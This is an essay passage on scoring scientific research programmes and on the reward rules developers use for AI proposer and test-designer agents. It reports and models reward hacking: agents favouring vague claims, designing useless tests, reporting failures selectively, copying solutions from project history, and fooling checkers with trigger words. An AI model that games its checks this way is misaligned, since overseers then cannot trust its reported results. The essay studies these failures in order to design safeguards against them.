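
The simplest measure of progress is the number of successful predictions that the proposer recorded before anyone saw the results. This requires a dated log that the proposer cannot edit, and predictions worded precisely enough to settle what counts as success. AI agents can already record predictions in advance. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a large population of AI researchers in which one laboratory wrote a numerical prediction into its funding proposal, then reported that the measurement did not match it.

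Registration also prevents a proposer from trying several analyses and reporting only the best one. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how much this practice can reduce the share of positive findings that are true. If 10% of tested hypotheses are true, and a test detects 80% of real effects and gives a positive result for 5% of false hypotheses, 64% of positive findings are true. If trying several analyses raises the false-positive rate to 20%, only 31% are true. Registration can prevent that fall, but it can't raise the figure above 64%, because it doesn't improve the hypotheses or the test.

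A count of registered successes also doesn't measure how surprising each one was. A proposer could register a prediction that the next battery cell will lose some capacity and be right every time.

The date of a prediction doesn't always settle whether it was new. Lakatos first required a new fact to be unknown, which meant that Mercury's orbit could not count in favour of Einstein's theory, because astronomers had measured it long before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts if no rival programme predicts it and scientists did not devise the programme's hard core to explain it. The amendment allows Mercury's orbit to count, but it is much harder to check. A log can show when a proposer wrote down a prediction, but not which facts influenced the hypothesis, especially if the proposer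 is a language model trained on text describing most of them.

Lakatos expected people to disagree about whether a result is new, and wrote that they need common sense to decide and some way to appeal. He also thought that some disputes over priority matter to science because they affect which programme gets credit for a result. Copernicus's followers predicted the phases of Venus, while supporters of Tycho Brahe's rival system explained them only afterwards, so the observation counted only for the Copernican programme.

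### Meehl's index

Paul Meehl, who thought a theory had to earn its defence through risky successes, proposed an index that takes risk into account. It gives a high score to a precise prediction that comes close. In its simplest form, the score for one test is:

C = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

Here S is the width of the range in which the result could plausibly fall, I is the width of the range the theory allows, and D is how far the result fell outside the allowed range. The first factor measures accuracy and the second measures risk. A theory's overall score is the average over its tests.

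The battery additive again serves as an example, with a prediction about how much capacity treated cells keep after 500 cycles:

| Prediction | Result | Plausible range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% to 90% | 87% | 60% to 100% | 0.93 |
| 80% to 100% | 87% | 60% to 100% | 0.50 |
| 88% to 90% | 70% | 60% to 100% | 0.52 |
| 88% to 90% | 87% | 85% to 95% | 0.72 |

The precise prediction that narrowly fails gets a much better score than the vague one that succeeds. This matches Meehl's view that a near miss can be impressive. But a precise prediction that misses by 18 points also scores slightly better than the vague success, and that result is harder to defend.

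The last row shows that the score depends on the plausible range, which someone has to choose. A narrower range makes the same prediction look less risky and the same error look larger. The index also works only for numerical predictions, so it can't score a claim such as "this gene regulates that process". Finally, it doesn't account for what would happen if the theory were false. If untreated cells also keep 89% of their capacity, the score can be high even though the additive does nothing.

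### Description length and adjustable numbers

Another way to detect ad hoc changes is to measure how much they complicate a theory. The *minimum description length* principle, which the computer scientist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, scores a theory by the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to state the data using the theory. A change is an improvement if it lowers the total. Some descendants of the program-learning system Popper use a less general version of this scoring.

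If a laboratory has 128 results, singling out one exception takes 7 bits, because 2⁷ = 128. Suppose adding the words "except in cells from the second factory" to a theory takes 10 bits. The addition is worth making if it explains two exceptions, which saves 14 bits, but not if it explains only one, which saves 7.

The measure needs a fixed language for stating theories. In a language with a short name for the second factory, the same addition might take only 4 bits and be worthwhile for a single exception. The measure also gives a change made after seeing the data the same credit as one made before. This is sometimes an advantage, though Lakatos would have called it a defect. In Bohr's programme, for example, description length would immediately have favoured the ad hoc but correct switch from m² to m(m + 1), because the new formula was hardly longer and fitted much better.

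In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a reason to expect ad hoc theories to predict badly. A theory with many adjustable numbers can fit the accidents in a set of data as well as the pattern, and the accidents will be different next time. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data from the score:

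log L − k

The score is ln L − k, where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the existing data and k is the number of adjustable numbers. Adding an adjustable number therefore raises the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Forster and Sober suggested that a programme degenerates when it loses simplicity without a sufficient gain in fit. If six changes add one adjustable number each, the score falls by 1.4 when together they make the data 100 times as probable and rises by 0.9 when they make the data 1,000 times as probable.

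This needs no judgement about which facts are new, but the estimate applies only to more data of the same kind. A model fitted to cells at room temperature may get an excellent score but predict poorly in the cold. The score also counts only the numbers the proposer fits to the data. If the proposer searches through twenty possible causes of a failure and settles on humidity, the search adds nothing to k.

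### A threshold for degenerating programmes

Pollanen considers whether a programme's findings become more or less reliable as researchers build on them. Let Λ be the probability that a true hypothesis passes a test divided by the probability that a false one does. Let c be the probability that a follow-up hypothesis is true if the finding it builds on is true. In the model, every follow-up to a false finding is false. Pollanen calls c × Λ the *progress ratio*, and the programme degenerates if this ratio is 1 or less.

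If a share r of the current findings is true, a share r × c of the next hypotheses will be true. Testing then multiplies their odds of being true by Λ. When r is small, the share of true findings in the next round is about r × c × Λ, which is larger than r only if c × Λ is more than 1.

Pollanen's example of decline is candidate gene research, in which geneticists picked a gene in advance and looked for a link to a trait. With illustrative values of 7 for Λ and 0.10 for c, the progress ratio is 0.7, and the share of true findings falls from 12.5% to 8.1%, 5.4% and 3.7% over three further rounds. Geneticists ended this decline by switching to studies of the whole genome with a far stricter significance threshold, which raised Λ to about 16 million.

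For the battery laboratory's usual test, Λ is 2.25. If a single pass counts as a finding, more than 44% of the follow-ups to true findings must be true to prevent a decline. If the laboratory requires three independent passes, Λ rises to 11.4, and about 9% is enough. If c, the share of these follow-ups that are true, is 20%, the programme would collapse under the single test, but under three tests the share of true findings would settle at about 62%. If a programme is degenerating by this measure, the laboratory should therefore try stricter tests before ending it.

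The difficult input is c, because nobody can observe it directly. A laboratory could estimate it by testing a random sample of follow-up hypotheses much more thoroughly than usual, but this would use part of the budget. The ratio also puts programmes that make the unlikely predictions Lakatos and Meehl valued at a disadvantage, because such programmes will have a low c unless their tests are very strict.

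A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee reliable findings either. If Λ is 16 and c is 0.10, the ratio is 1.6, but the share of true findings settles at only 40%. Pollanen acknowledges that the threshold measures only reliability, and doesn't detect theoretical stagnation or changes made after the fact. A programme could keep passing by publishing findings that are reliable but trivial.

### An invented ledger

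A developer might try to combine these ideas in a single account for each programme. The following ledger is invented to show how that could work. It has two rules:

- A successful new prediction earns log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the chance that it would have succeeded without the programme. A prediction with a chance of 1 in 8 earns 3 bits.
- A patch, meaning a change made to remove an anomaly, costs log₂ N bits, where N is the number of equally plausible patches the proposer could have chosen. A patch chosen from 16 options costs 4 bits.

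Each successful prediction adds 3 bits to a programme's score. Each patch subtracts 4, because any one of 16 equally plausible patches has only a sixteenth of the probability. Programme A has made four successful predictions and two patches, so it scores 4 × 3 − 2 × 4 = +4 bits. Programme B has made six patches and no new predictions, so it scores −24. If the inputs are right, each added bit doubles a programme's odds under Bayes' rule, so A's score multiplies its odds by 16.

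The result for A depends on how many options someone counts:

| Options for each patch | Cost of each patch | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | +8 | −12 |
| 16 | 4 bits | +4 | −24 |
| 64 | 6 bits | 0 | −36 |
| 256 | 8 bits | −4 | −48 |

B cannot score above zero under any way of counting, because it has no successful predictions. The ledger is therefore fairly reliable at identifying a programme that consists only of patches. It is much less reliable for a programme like A, which has both successes and patches, and laboratories most need help with such cases.

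A low count favors the proposer and a high one favors its critics, so neither should do the counting. A separate model could list the possible patches before the proposer chooses one, but it would have to judge which are really different. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. If a list of 4,000 patches were equally repetitive, the penalty for choosing one would be 12 bits if every patch were counted and 7.6 bits if only the 200 distinct ones were. The difference for that single patch is larger than A's entire balance.

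The estimate of p matters just as much. If each of A's predictions had an even chance of succeeding anyway, each one counts for 1 bit instead of 3, and A's balance falls to −4.

A more basic fault is that the ledger omits failed predictions. A worthless programme that makes 32 predictions, each with a 1 in 8 chance of success, can expect four successes, which add 12 bits. To prevent this, the proposer should state a probability for each prediction in advance. If the proposer states 90% each time, a success adds log₂(0.9/0.125), or 2.8 bits, and a failure subtracts 3.1. The worthless programme's expected total is then about −76 bits.

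AI researchers have already had a similar dispute over accounting. In the population that Asaria and colleagues describe, several laboratories studied whether developers can save computing power by growing a language model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One laboratory found that the same kind of result led to opposite verdicts, depending on how it counted the computing power used. Another then included the small model's training in the grown model's total and still reported a saving of about 30%, but the laboratories that have tested this claim do not all agree.

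### Reducing effort gradually

All these measures are too uncertain to justify suddenly switching from full support to none. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community often does best by dividing its members between rival approaches, even when everyone agrees which one is more promising. Each extra researcher adds less to an approach that already has many, so another researcher may be more useful elsewhere.

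Imagine a laboratory with ten cyclers and two programmes, exactly one of which is sound. Each cycler assigned to the sound programme has an independent 20% chance of producing a breakthrough this month. If the leading programme has a 70% chance of being the sound one, giving it all ten cyclers yields a 62% chance of a breakthrough. Giving three to its rival raises the chance to 70%. The best division changes as the evidence accumulates:

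| Chance that the leading programme is sound | Cyclers for the leader | Cyclers for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 85% | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 |

The rival loses its cyclers one or two at a time, so a small error in the estimate has only a small effect. Feyerabend's question arises again when the laboratory must decide whether to take away the last cycler, but by then waiting a little longer uses only a tenth of its capacity.

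Feyerabend had recommended something similar in his essay attacking Lakatos. He wanted science to combine *tenacity*, which means keeping ideas despite difficulties, with *proliferation*, which means introducing new ideas even when the accepted ones seem sound. Kitcher's argument adds a way to work out how much of each a group can sustain.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how groups of scientists can stop trying different methods too early. He simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used whichever method seemed better, then updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule using their own results and their contacts' results. If everyone saw every result, a few unlucky trials could lead the whole group to drop the better method, and nobody then collected the data that would have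 corrected the mistake. Groups with fewer connections settled on the better method more often, but took longer.

Zollman's real example was stomach ulcers. In 1954, the physician Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria, but his stain showed bacteria poorly. Most researchers in effect applied the one-strike rule to this flawed test and gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

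Stubbornness also helped in the simulations, even when everyone shared everything, because some scientists who began with strong opinions stayed with the better method through a run of bad results. But stubbornness combined with limited communication did harm, because the scientists remained divided for too long.

Later work narrowed these conclusions. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard because there were few scientists, small experiments or a small difference between the methods. Otherwise, sharing more was better. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of Zollman's assumptions and found that the effect of communication varied greatly with the conditions. A developer should therefore not restrict what agents share as a general policy, and stronger tests would remove much of the need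 to do so.

Asaria and colleagues nevertheless chose to restrict communication moderately among their population of about ten thousand AI researchers. Laboratories present their results at periodic conferences, so different approaches have some time to develop before everyone learns which is ahead. Among the lead researchers, "mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend work that already shows results, and "skeptics" try to replicate or refute it. A panel of three AI judges decides which proposals receive computing power, so a programme shrinks when its new proposals stop winning grants. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared this arrangement with a central planner or an unorganized population given the same computing power.

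### Teams that form and retire

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) offers some experimental evidence from a smaller system. Its AI agents, usually nine, divide themselves into teams, each with its own research direction. Some agents propose experiments and others run them. Every agent can see all the results, including failures, and each team keeps a registry of dead ends with the reason for each rejection. If an apparent improvement is small enough to be noise, the agents repeat the run with a different random seed before accepting it.

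When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen their discussion. They can retire the team's direction, merge or split teams, or form a new team around another idea. The affected teams must first endorse most of these changes, which protects a team from a hasty majority but also gives it a say in whether it continues.

One task was to improve the training of a small language model through five-minute experiments. AutoScientists took 34 experiments to reach the same performance that Autoresearch, a single-agent system, reached in 65. Both systems then started from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, and were given the same list of dead ends. AutoScientists found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch found none in 100. Autoresearch kept adjusting settings that were already close to their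 best values, and never proposed the change that gave AutoScientists its first success.

This comparison does not show how much the agents gained by reorganizing, because AutoScientists also had more agents, who criticized one another's proposals. Gao and colleagues therefore tested versions with fixed teams. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower was better. From a starting score of 0.998, the system reached 0.9833 with teams that the researchers defined in advance, 0.9806 when the agents formed their own teams but could not change them later, and 0.9777 in the full version. Later reorganization thus accounts for only about a seventh of the total improvement on this task.

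A run of ten experiments without an improvement is weak evidence that a direction is exhausted. AutoScientists improved on its own best model in 7 of 93 experiments, or about 7.5%. At that rate, a team would go ten experiments without an improvement 46% of the time. Such a false alarm does little harm in AutoScientists, because it leads to a discussion and the team may carry on. Software that ended programmes automatically after a run of failures would have to wait for 39 in a row to make this mistake at most 5% of the time.

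## What each reward rule teaches proposers and test designers

When developers reward agents according to a rule for failed tests, they may reinforce habits that nobody wanted, and an agent can pick up these habits without intending to cheat.

### Bold and vague claims under the one-strike rule

Suppose a proposer can make one of two claims about a battery additive. The bold claim, that it doubles the life of a cell, is worth 10 points, has a 30% chance of being true, and has a false-refutation rate of 10%. The vague claim, that it has some effect on how cells age, is worth 1 point, has a 99% chance of being true, and has a false-refutation rate of 1%. A false claim fails each test 60% of the time. All these numbers are illustrative.

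The proposer collects the points only if its claim passes every test. With n tests and a false-refutation rate of f, the expected reward is roughly:

points × probability that the claim is true × (1 − f)ⁿ

The table adds the small amount that false claims earn by passing every test through luck:

| Number of tests | Bold claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
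| 20 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The vague claim earns more reward when there are 12 or more tests. A developer who adds tests to make results more reliable could therefore train the proposer to make safer and less useful claims, even if every test is fair.

The table gives the reward per claim, and the result depends on that choice. If the laboratory has a fixed number of tests and the proposer can replace a failed claim at once, bold claims keep their advantage for longer. With a limit of 20 tests per claim, a bold claim uses only 3.8 tests on average, because most bold claims are false and fail early, while a vague claim uses about 18. The bold claim then earns about 0.10 points per test and the vague one about 0.04. It is therefore safer to score a proposer on what it achieves with all its tests than to score each hypothesis separately.

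Someone also has to decide that the bold claim is worth 10 points. If a language model decides, the proposer may learn to make ordinary claims sound important. In *HypoForge* (2026), a hypothesis generator learns to raise the quality score that a separate discriminator gives its hypotheses. This score does not come from experiments, so it could favour hypotheses that merely read well.

### Paying for refutations

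Now suppose a test designer earns one point whenever a hypothesis fails its test, and 10% of the hypotheses are true. It can choose among three kinds of test:

| Test | A true hypothesis fails | A false hypothesis fails | Points from 1,000 tests | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 60% | 550 | 6 |
| Underpowered | 90% | 95% | 945 | 1.06 |
| Impossible to pass | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1 |

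The designer earns the most from an underpowered test, which reveals almost nothing. Such a test might compare two treated cells with two untreated ones and count anything short of a statistically significant improvement as a failure. At a significance level of 5%, a useless additive fails 95% of the time, and a working one fails 90% of the time if the test has only a 10% chance of detecting a real improvement.

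The designer could write a test that no additive can pass by requiring treated cells to last longer than any cell the laboratory has ever made. If the software counts unfinished tests as failures, the designer could ask for a year of cycling when the budget covers a month. The designer could also test for something the hypothesis never implied, such as faster charging.

AI checkers sometimes raise unreasonable objections even without such a reward. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes economic theory research in which one AI model attacks claims that another helped develop. Some of the attacking model's objections came from mismatched conventions, and others were requests for a more general result than the argument needed. A person had to separate these from the real errors.

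### Tests that rejected correct software

The best-documented unfair tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. An AI model reads a problem description and changes the code, which hidden tests then check. The model must pass every test, so the benchmark in effect applies the one-strike rule.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

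- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** demanded details that the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it gave the function another name.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repairs of two others.
- **Other flaws** affected the remaining 5.1%.

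The audit covered problems that o3 found hard, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if all 362 unaudited problems are sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the benchmark.

Unfair tests also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A proposer that faces unfair tests can gain more from learning what the test designer expects than from finding better hypotheses.

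OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's 731 public problems are broken. Some of its tests wrongly pass incomplete work. Some models also got around the tests by copying the correct solution from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

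The people who wrote these tests were checking particular changes to their own software and got no reward for each refutation. The benchmarks' creators later reused the tests to judge other solutions. The audits therefore show that unfair tests can be common without any bad incentive, but they do not measure how much worse a bad incentive would make the tests.

Laboratory tests also differ from software tests. A software test that requires a certain function name will always reject a correct solution that uses a different one, whereas a noisy battery test may reject a working additive once and pass it the next time. Software auditors can also compare a test with a known correct solution, but a laboratory investigating a new additive has none. The laboratory also can't test as freely. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describe biomedical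 experiments as slow, expensive and only partly informative.

### Training test designers against known answers

Researchers have trained proposers and testers together, mostly on programming. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to write tests for it. They rewarded the coding model more when its code passed and the testing model more when the code failed. They also rewarded the testing model for writing valid tests, which they checked against a known correct solution.

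The score combines how often the tests are correct with how many faulty programs they catch. The smallest model scored 7.14 when the reward counted validity and difficulty equally. When the reward counted only difficulty, training became unstable and the score was 3.94, below the 4.35 of a model that had only learned from examples. This happened even though the software corrected wrong answers in the tests. When the reward counted only validity, the model wrote trivial tests.

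The test-writing model also had to predict the right answer to each test. When Wang and colleagues removed this requirement, the accuracy of its tests fell from 27% to 11%. A developer could similarly require a test designer to predict the result each test would give if the hypothesis were true, and check those predictions against additives already known to work.

One model should not be both proposer and test designer if each role affects its reward. Wang and colleagues warn that such a model can write trivial tests for its own code, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They did not measure this directly. Their single-model comparison prevented it by hiding the code from the model when it wrote tests.

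In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model for writing tests that a correct solution passes. Once about 75% of its tests met this standard, they rewarded only tests that a correct solution passes and a particular faulty program fails. When they started with this harder goal, the model received almost no reward to learn from. *ATGen* (2025) also rewards tests both for being accurate and for exposing faulty programs, and it makes the task harder by generating faulty programs that pass the current tests.

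Xu and colleagues then used the tests to choose among several programs, picking the one that passed the most. One unfair test therefore could not eliminate a correct program. If α is the chance that a test wrongly fails a correct solution, and δ is the chance that it passes a correct solution but fails a faulty one, the probability of choosing a faulty program is at most:

(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

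N is the number of programs, at least one of them correct, and K is the number of independent tests. The formula holds only if δ is larger than α. With 16 programs, α at 10% and δ at 60%, 59 tests guarantee that this probability is below 1%. If α rises to 30%, the same guarantee takes 163 tests. More tests can make up for unfair ones, but only if the tests catch faulty programs more often than they reject correct ones.

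FALCA, Dou and colleagues' web-search system with separate Falsifiers, is closer to scientific inquiry. Adding Falsifiers to a model not trained in this method raised its average score on five benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5, although its score on one fell from 65.0 to 62.1. After training, the average reached 64.7, compared with 52.8 for a version without Falsifiers. The reward depends on a correct final answer, progress towards it, and a language model's judgement of how useful each step was, not simply on refutations.

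All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. None trained a proposer of scientific hypotheses against a designer of laboratory tests, and none compared the one-strike rule with tolerance or running totals. Claims about what those rules would teach scientific agents therefore still rest on argument rather than experiments.

### Learning from wrong verdicts

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how a checker's mistakes affect training. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built specific errors into the program that checked the answers.

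In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting symbol. Training slowed while the model learned to avoid the symbol, but it eventually became about as accurate as a model trained with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When the trigger word was "python" instead, the model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

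These results suggest that false refutations are less dangerous than false passes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same argument, because a false pass teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward.

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and make those with below-average reward less frequent. Under these methods, withholding reward from a good hypothesis discourages similar ones. This effect is harmless when a model learns to avoid a formatting symbol, but if precise claims fail more often than vague ones, a proposer may learn to avoid precision.

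### Patches, protected cores and easy predictions

Tolerating anomalies gives proposers much less reason to be vague, because a bold programme can survive a failed test. It also gives them new ways to earn reward without making discoveries.

If the proposer earns reward for as long as its programme continues, it will learn to respond to each failure by changing an auxiliary assumption, such as the purity of the electrolyte, and carrying on. Lakatos required each change to yield a new prediction, but if the reward counts only successful predictions, the proposer will choose easy ones. A prediction with a 95% chance of success earns almost five times as much on average as one with a 20% chance, even though the harder one would reveal far more. The proposer can also earn more by splitting one easy prediction into ten, such as one for each cell.

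The hard core also gives proposers an incentive to move claims into it, especially those most likely to fail. Suppose a programme contains ten claims, each worth one point while it stands. Each claim in the protective belt has a 30% chance of being dropped in the next round of testing, and claims in the core have none. With two claims in the core, the proposer expects to keep 7.6 points. With eight, it expects to keep 9.4.

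A test designer can also learn bad habits under tolerance. If anomalies never end a programme, a designer rewarded for ending programmes has little reason to look for them. If it instead earns a point for each anomaly, it will produce many trivial ones. For example, it could earn more by finding twenty small errors in a simplified battery model than by finding the one result that would justify abandoning the model.

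### Repeated tests and missing failures

A running total can account for how informative each test is, but only if its inputs are right. In the battery example, each pass multiplied the odds by 2.25, and four passes were enough to accept an additive. If the software gives every pass this much credit, however easy the test, the proposer will learn to ask for easy tests. A useless additive that passes an easy test 95% of the time has an 81% chance of passing four in a row.

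Calculating the credit for each test separately solves this problem. If a working additive passes the easy test 99% of the time and a useless one passes it 95% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Reaching the same threshold of 19 then takes 72 passes in a row. But an agent that estimates these rates itself can exaggerate the difference between them.

Repeating an analysis can have the same effect as choosing easy tests. If a proposer analyses one set of cells in four similar ways and counts four passes, the total crosses the threshold even though the laboratory has run only one experiment.

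Selective reporting also breaks the e-value guarantee. With POPPER's conversion, only p-values below 0.25 raise the combined e-value. If there is no effect and an agent reports only those results, the e-values it reports average 2 instead of 1. After three such reports, the expected combined e-value is 8. The threshold limits errors only if the combined e-value includes every test the agent runs.

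### Planting hypotheses with known answers

A developer can check whether a test designer is fair by planting hypotheses already known to be true or false among those it tests. For batteries, these could concern additives known to work and others known not to. The designer doesn't know which hypotheses were planted. It earns a point when a planted false hypothesis fails and loses a point when a planted true one fails.

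For one plant of each kind, the expected payment is the detection rate minus the false-refutation rate. This is 0.5 for the careful test in the earlier table, 0.05 for the underpowered test, and zero for the test that nothing can pass. Counting refutations ranked these tests in reverse order.

Measuring the error rates accurately takes many plants. If 3 of 30 true plants fail, the best estimate of the false-refutation rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. The answer key can also be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for weaknesses in checkers by comparing them with stricter ones before training, and acknowledges that even a strict checker is only a stand-in for the truth.

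The test designer may also learn to recognize the planted cases. Additives that definitely work tend to be well known, so a language model could learn to test only familiar molecules fairly. Disguising the names would help, although the model may still identify the molecules from their chemistry.

The developer needs to keep measuring the checker's error rates throughout training by adding new planted cases. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with very few false passes at the start could still cause complete collapse, because the model learned to produce the answers that fooled the checker.

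### Replicating before refuting

Replication reduces the incentive to be vague. If a failure counts only when an independent repeat also fails, the bold claim's false-refutation rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its expected reward over 20 tests rises from 0.36 to 2.45. The vague claim's reward rises only from 0.81 to 0.99, so the bold claim now earns more.

Replication works only if the repeat can avoid the original mistake, as OPERA's loose fibre showed. A software test that requires a function name the task never mentioned will reject a correct solution however often someone runs it. Replication corrects for chance errors, but a test with the wrong requirements needs a different remedy.

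The agent that repeats the test should earn the same amount whatever it finds. If it earns more for confirming a failure, it has the same incentive as the original test designer. The developer should also occasionally give it planted tests with known results to check that it is working carefully.

### Checking a test before it runs

Before the laboratory runs a test, a third party can check it for unfair demands by asking whether the laboratory can finish it, whether the prediction follows from the hypothesis, and how often a true hypothesis would pass. POPPER's relevance check covers part of this.

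Even a careful check can miss many serious flaws. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. A later audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of those 500. The reviewers also had an easier task than judging a laboratory test, because they could read the code and compare it with a known solution.

AI reviewers cost less but make their own errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checkers, describes one that passed only 2.0% of incorrect answers in a calibration test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Adding reviewers may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The review cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

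Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge. Their critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer, so it did not have to invent objections. In three of five model pairings, the critic reduced the judge's rate of false passes by 7 to 10 percentage points, without much change in false rejections. It made no significant difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge often repeated the critic's view without checking it.

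A feasibility check could fail in the same way if the third party accepts the test designer's description of a test. The third party should have to check the test independently, such as by simulating it with a true hypothesis to see how often the hypothesis passes.

### Paying for tests that separate rivals

A test designer could instead earn reward for tests on which rival hypotheses make different predictions. A test that every additive fails would earn nothing, because it cannot favour one hypothesis over another. The designer would also have no reason to prefer either side.

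*ATLAS* (2026) builds several models of how a simulated learner makes choices, then selects the experiments on which the models disagree most. It needed about a tenth as many experiments as random selection to find good models, and it also did better than experiments designed by experts. The learners used known algorithms, so the researchers could check the models against them. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also chooses experiments that distinguish between hypotheses. On problems in physics, chemistry and gene regulation, it recovered more of the hidden mechanisms than earlier methods, with fewer experiments.

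This remedy depends on a good list of rival hypotheses. *LLM-AutoSciLab* notes that its performance depends on the quality of the hypotheses that language models generate. If every hypothesis on the list is wrong, the test designer can still earn reward for telling them apart. A proposer could also add absurd rivals that its preferred hypothesis will easily beat.

Asking several models for rival hypotheses, instead of one, adds only a little variety. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models to suggest new hypotheses to extend published papers. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten from ten different models contained 3.6. The developer should therefore set aside some reward for a test whose result none of the listed hypotheses predicted, if an independent repeat confirms the result.

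### Scoring stated probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* gives an agent its best expected score when the agent states the probability it believes. One example is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the proposer thinks its bold claim has a 30% chance of being true. If it reports 30%, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If it reports 90%, its expected penalty is 0.57. So the proposer can propose an unlikely hypothesis without overstating its confidence, and lose relatively little when the hypothesis fails.

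The rule rewards honesty only after the proposer has chosen a claim. The vague claim, stated at 99%, has an expected penalty of about 0.01, so a proposer that chooses its own claims will still prefer vague ones. The developer can correct for this by rewarding improvement over another forecaster. If a separate model also gives the vague claim a probability of 99%, the proposer gains nothing by giving the same probability. But the proposer could then look for claims that the other model forecasts poorly, whether or not they matter to science.

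The score also has to compare the forecast with an outcome, and the only outcomes the laboratory has are test results. A proposer will therefore learn to predict whether an additive will pass the test, including any errors the test tends to make. If every additive fails on a broken cycler, the best forecast is that the next one will fail too. This does no harm as long as everyone reads the number as the probability of passing the test, not the probability that the additive works.

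### Charging for patches and recording failures

A penalty for each patch discourages a proposer from repeatedly rescuing a programme. To set the penalty, the developer needs to know what each patch achieved. The system in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* keeps a tree of hypotheses that records the conflicts with the evidence that each revision removes and the earlier successes it loses. The developer could then easily identify a patch that removes one conflict but loses three successes.

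If the penalty for patching a hypothesis is too high, the proposer will abandon programmes that need only a small correction, such as Bohr's allowance for the motion of the nucleus. A proposer can also avoid the penalty by calling a patched hypothesis new, or by wording the original so loosely that it never needs a patch. The developer could make proposers less likely to abandon such programmes by cancelling the penalty when the patch leads to a risky prediction that succeeds. Another model could prevent relabelling by comparing each new hypothesis with earlier ones.

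Both the patch charge and the running total require a complete record of failures. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before running any simulation or automated experiment. Software can register them automatically, so an agent would have to take extra steps to avoid it. An agent can still test 1,000 false hypotheses and find 50 that pass at the 5% significance level, but registration lets readers see the other 950.

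Developers do not yet publish such records consistently. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which others need to reproduce a run.

Past failures can also improve training. Wang and colleagues kept a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier code had failed and gave them to later versions. Without it, the code model's score on one benchmark fell from 72.7% to 69.7%. The Mistake Book drops a test once the code passes it, which suits training but would leave gaps in a scientific record.

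An append-only log prevents an agent from deleting a failure, but not from leaving it out. The cycler and the software that runs the tests should therefore write to the log directly, and the agent should have no other way to run a test. But if every recorded failure lowers the proposer's reward, the proposer will again learn to make claims that rarely fail.
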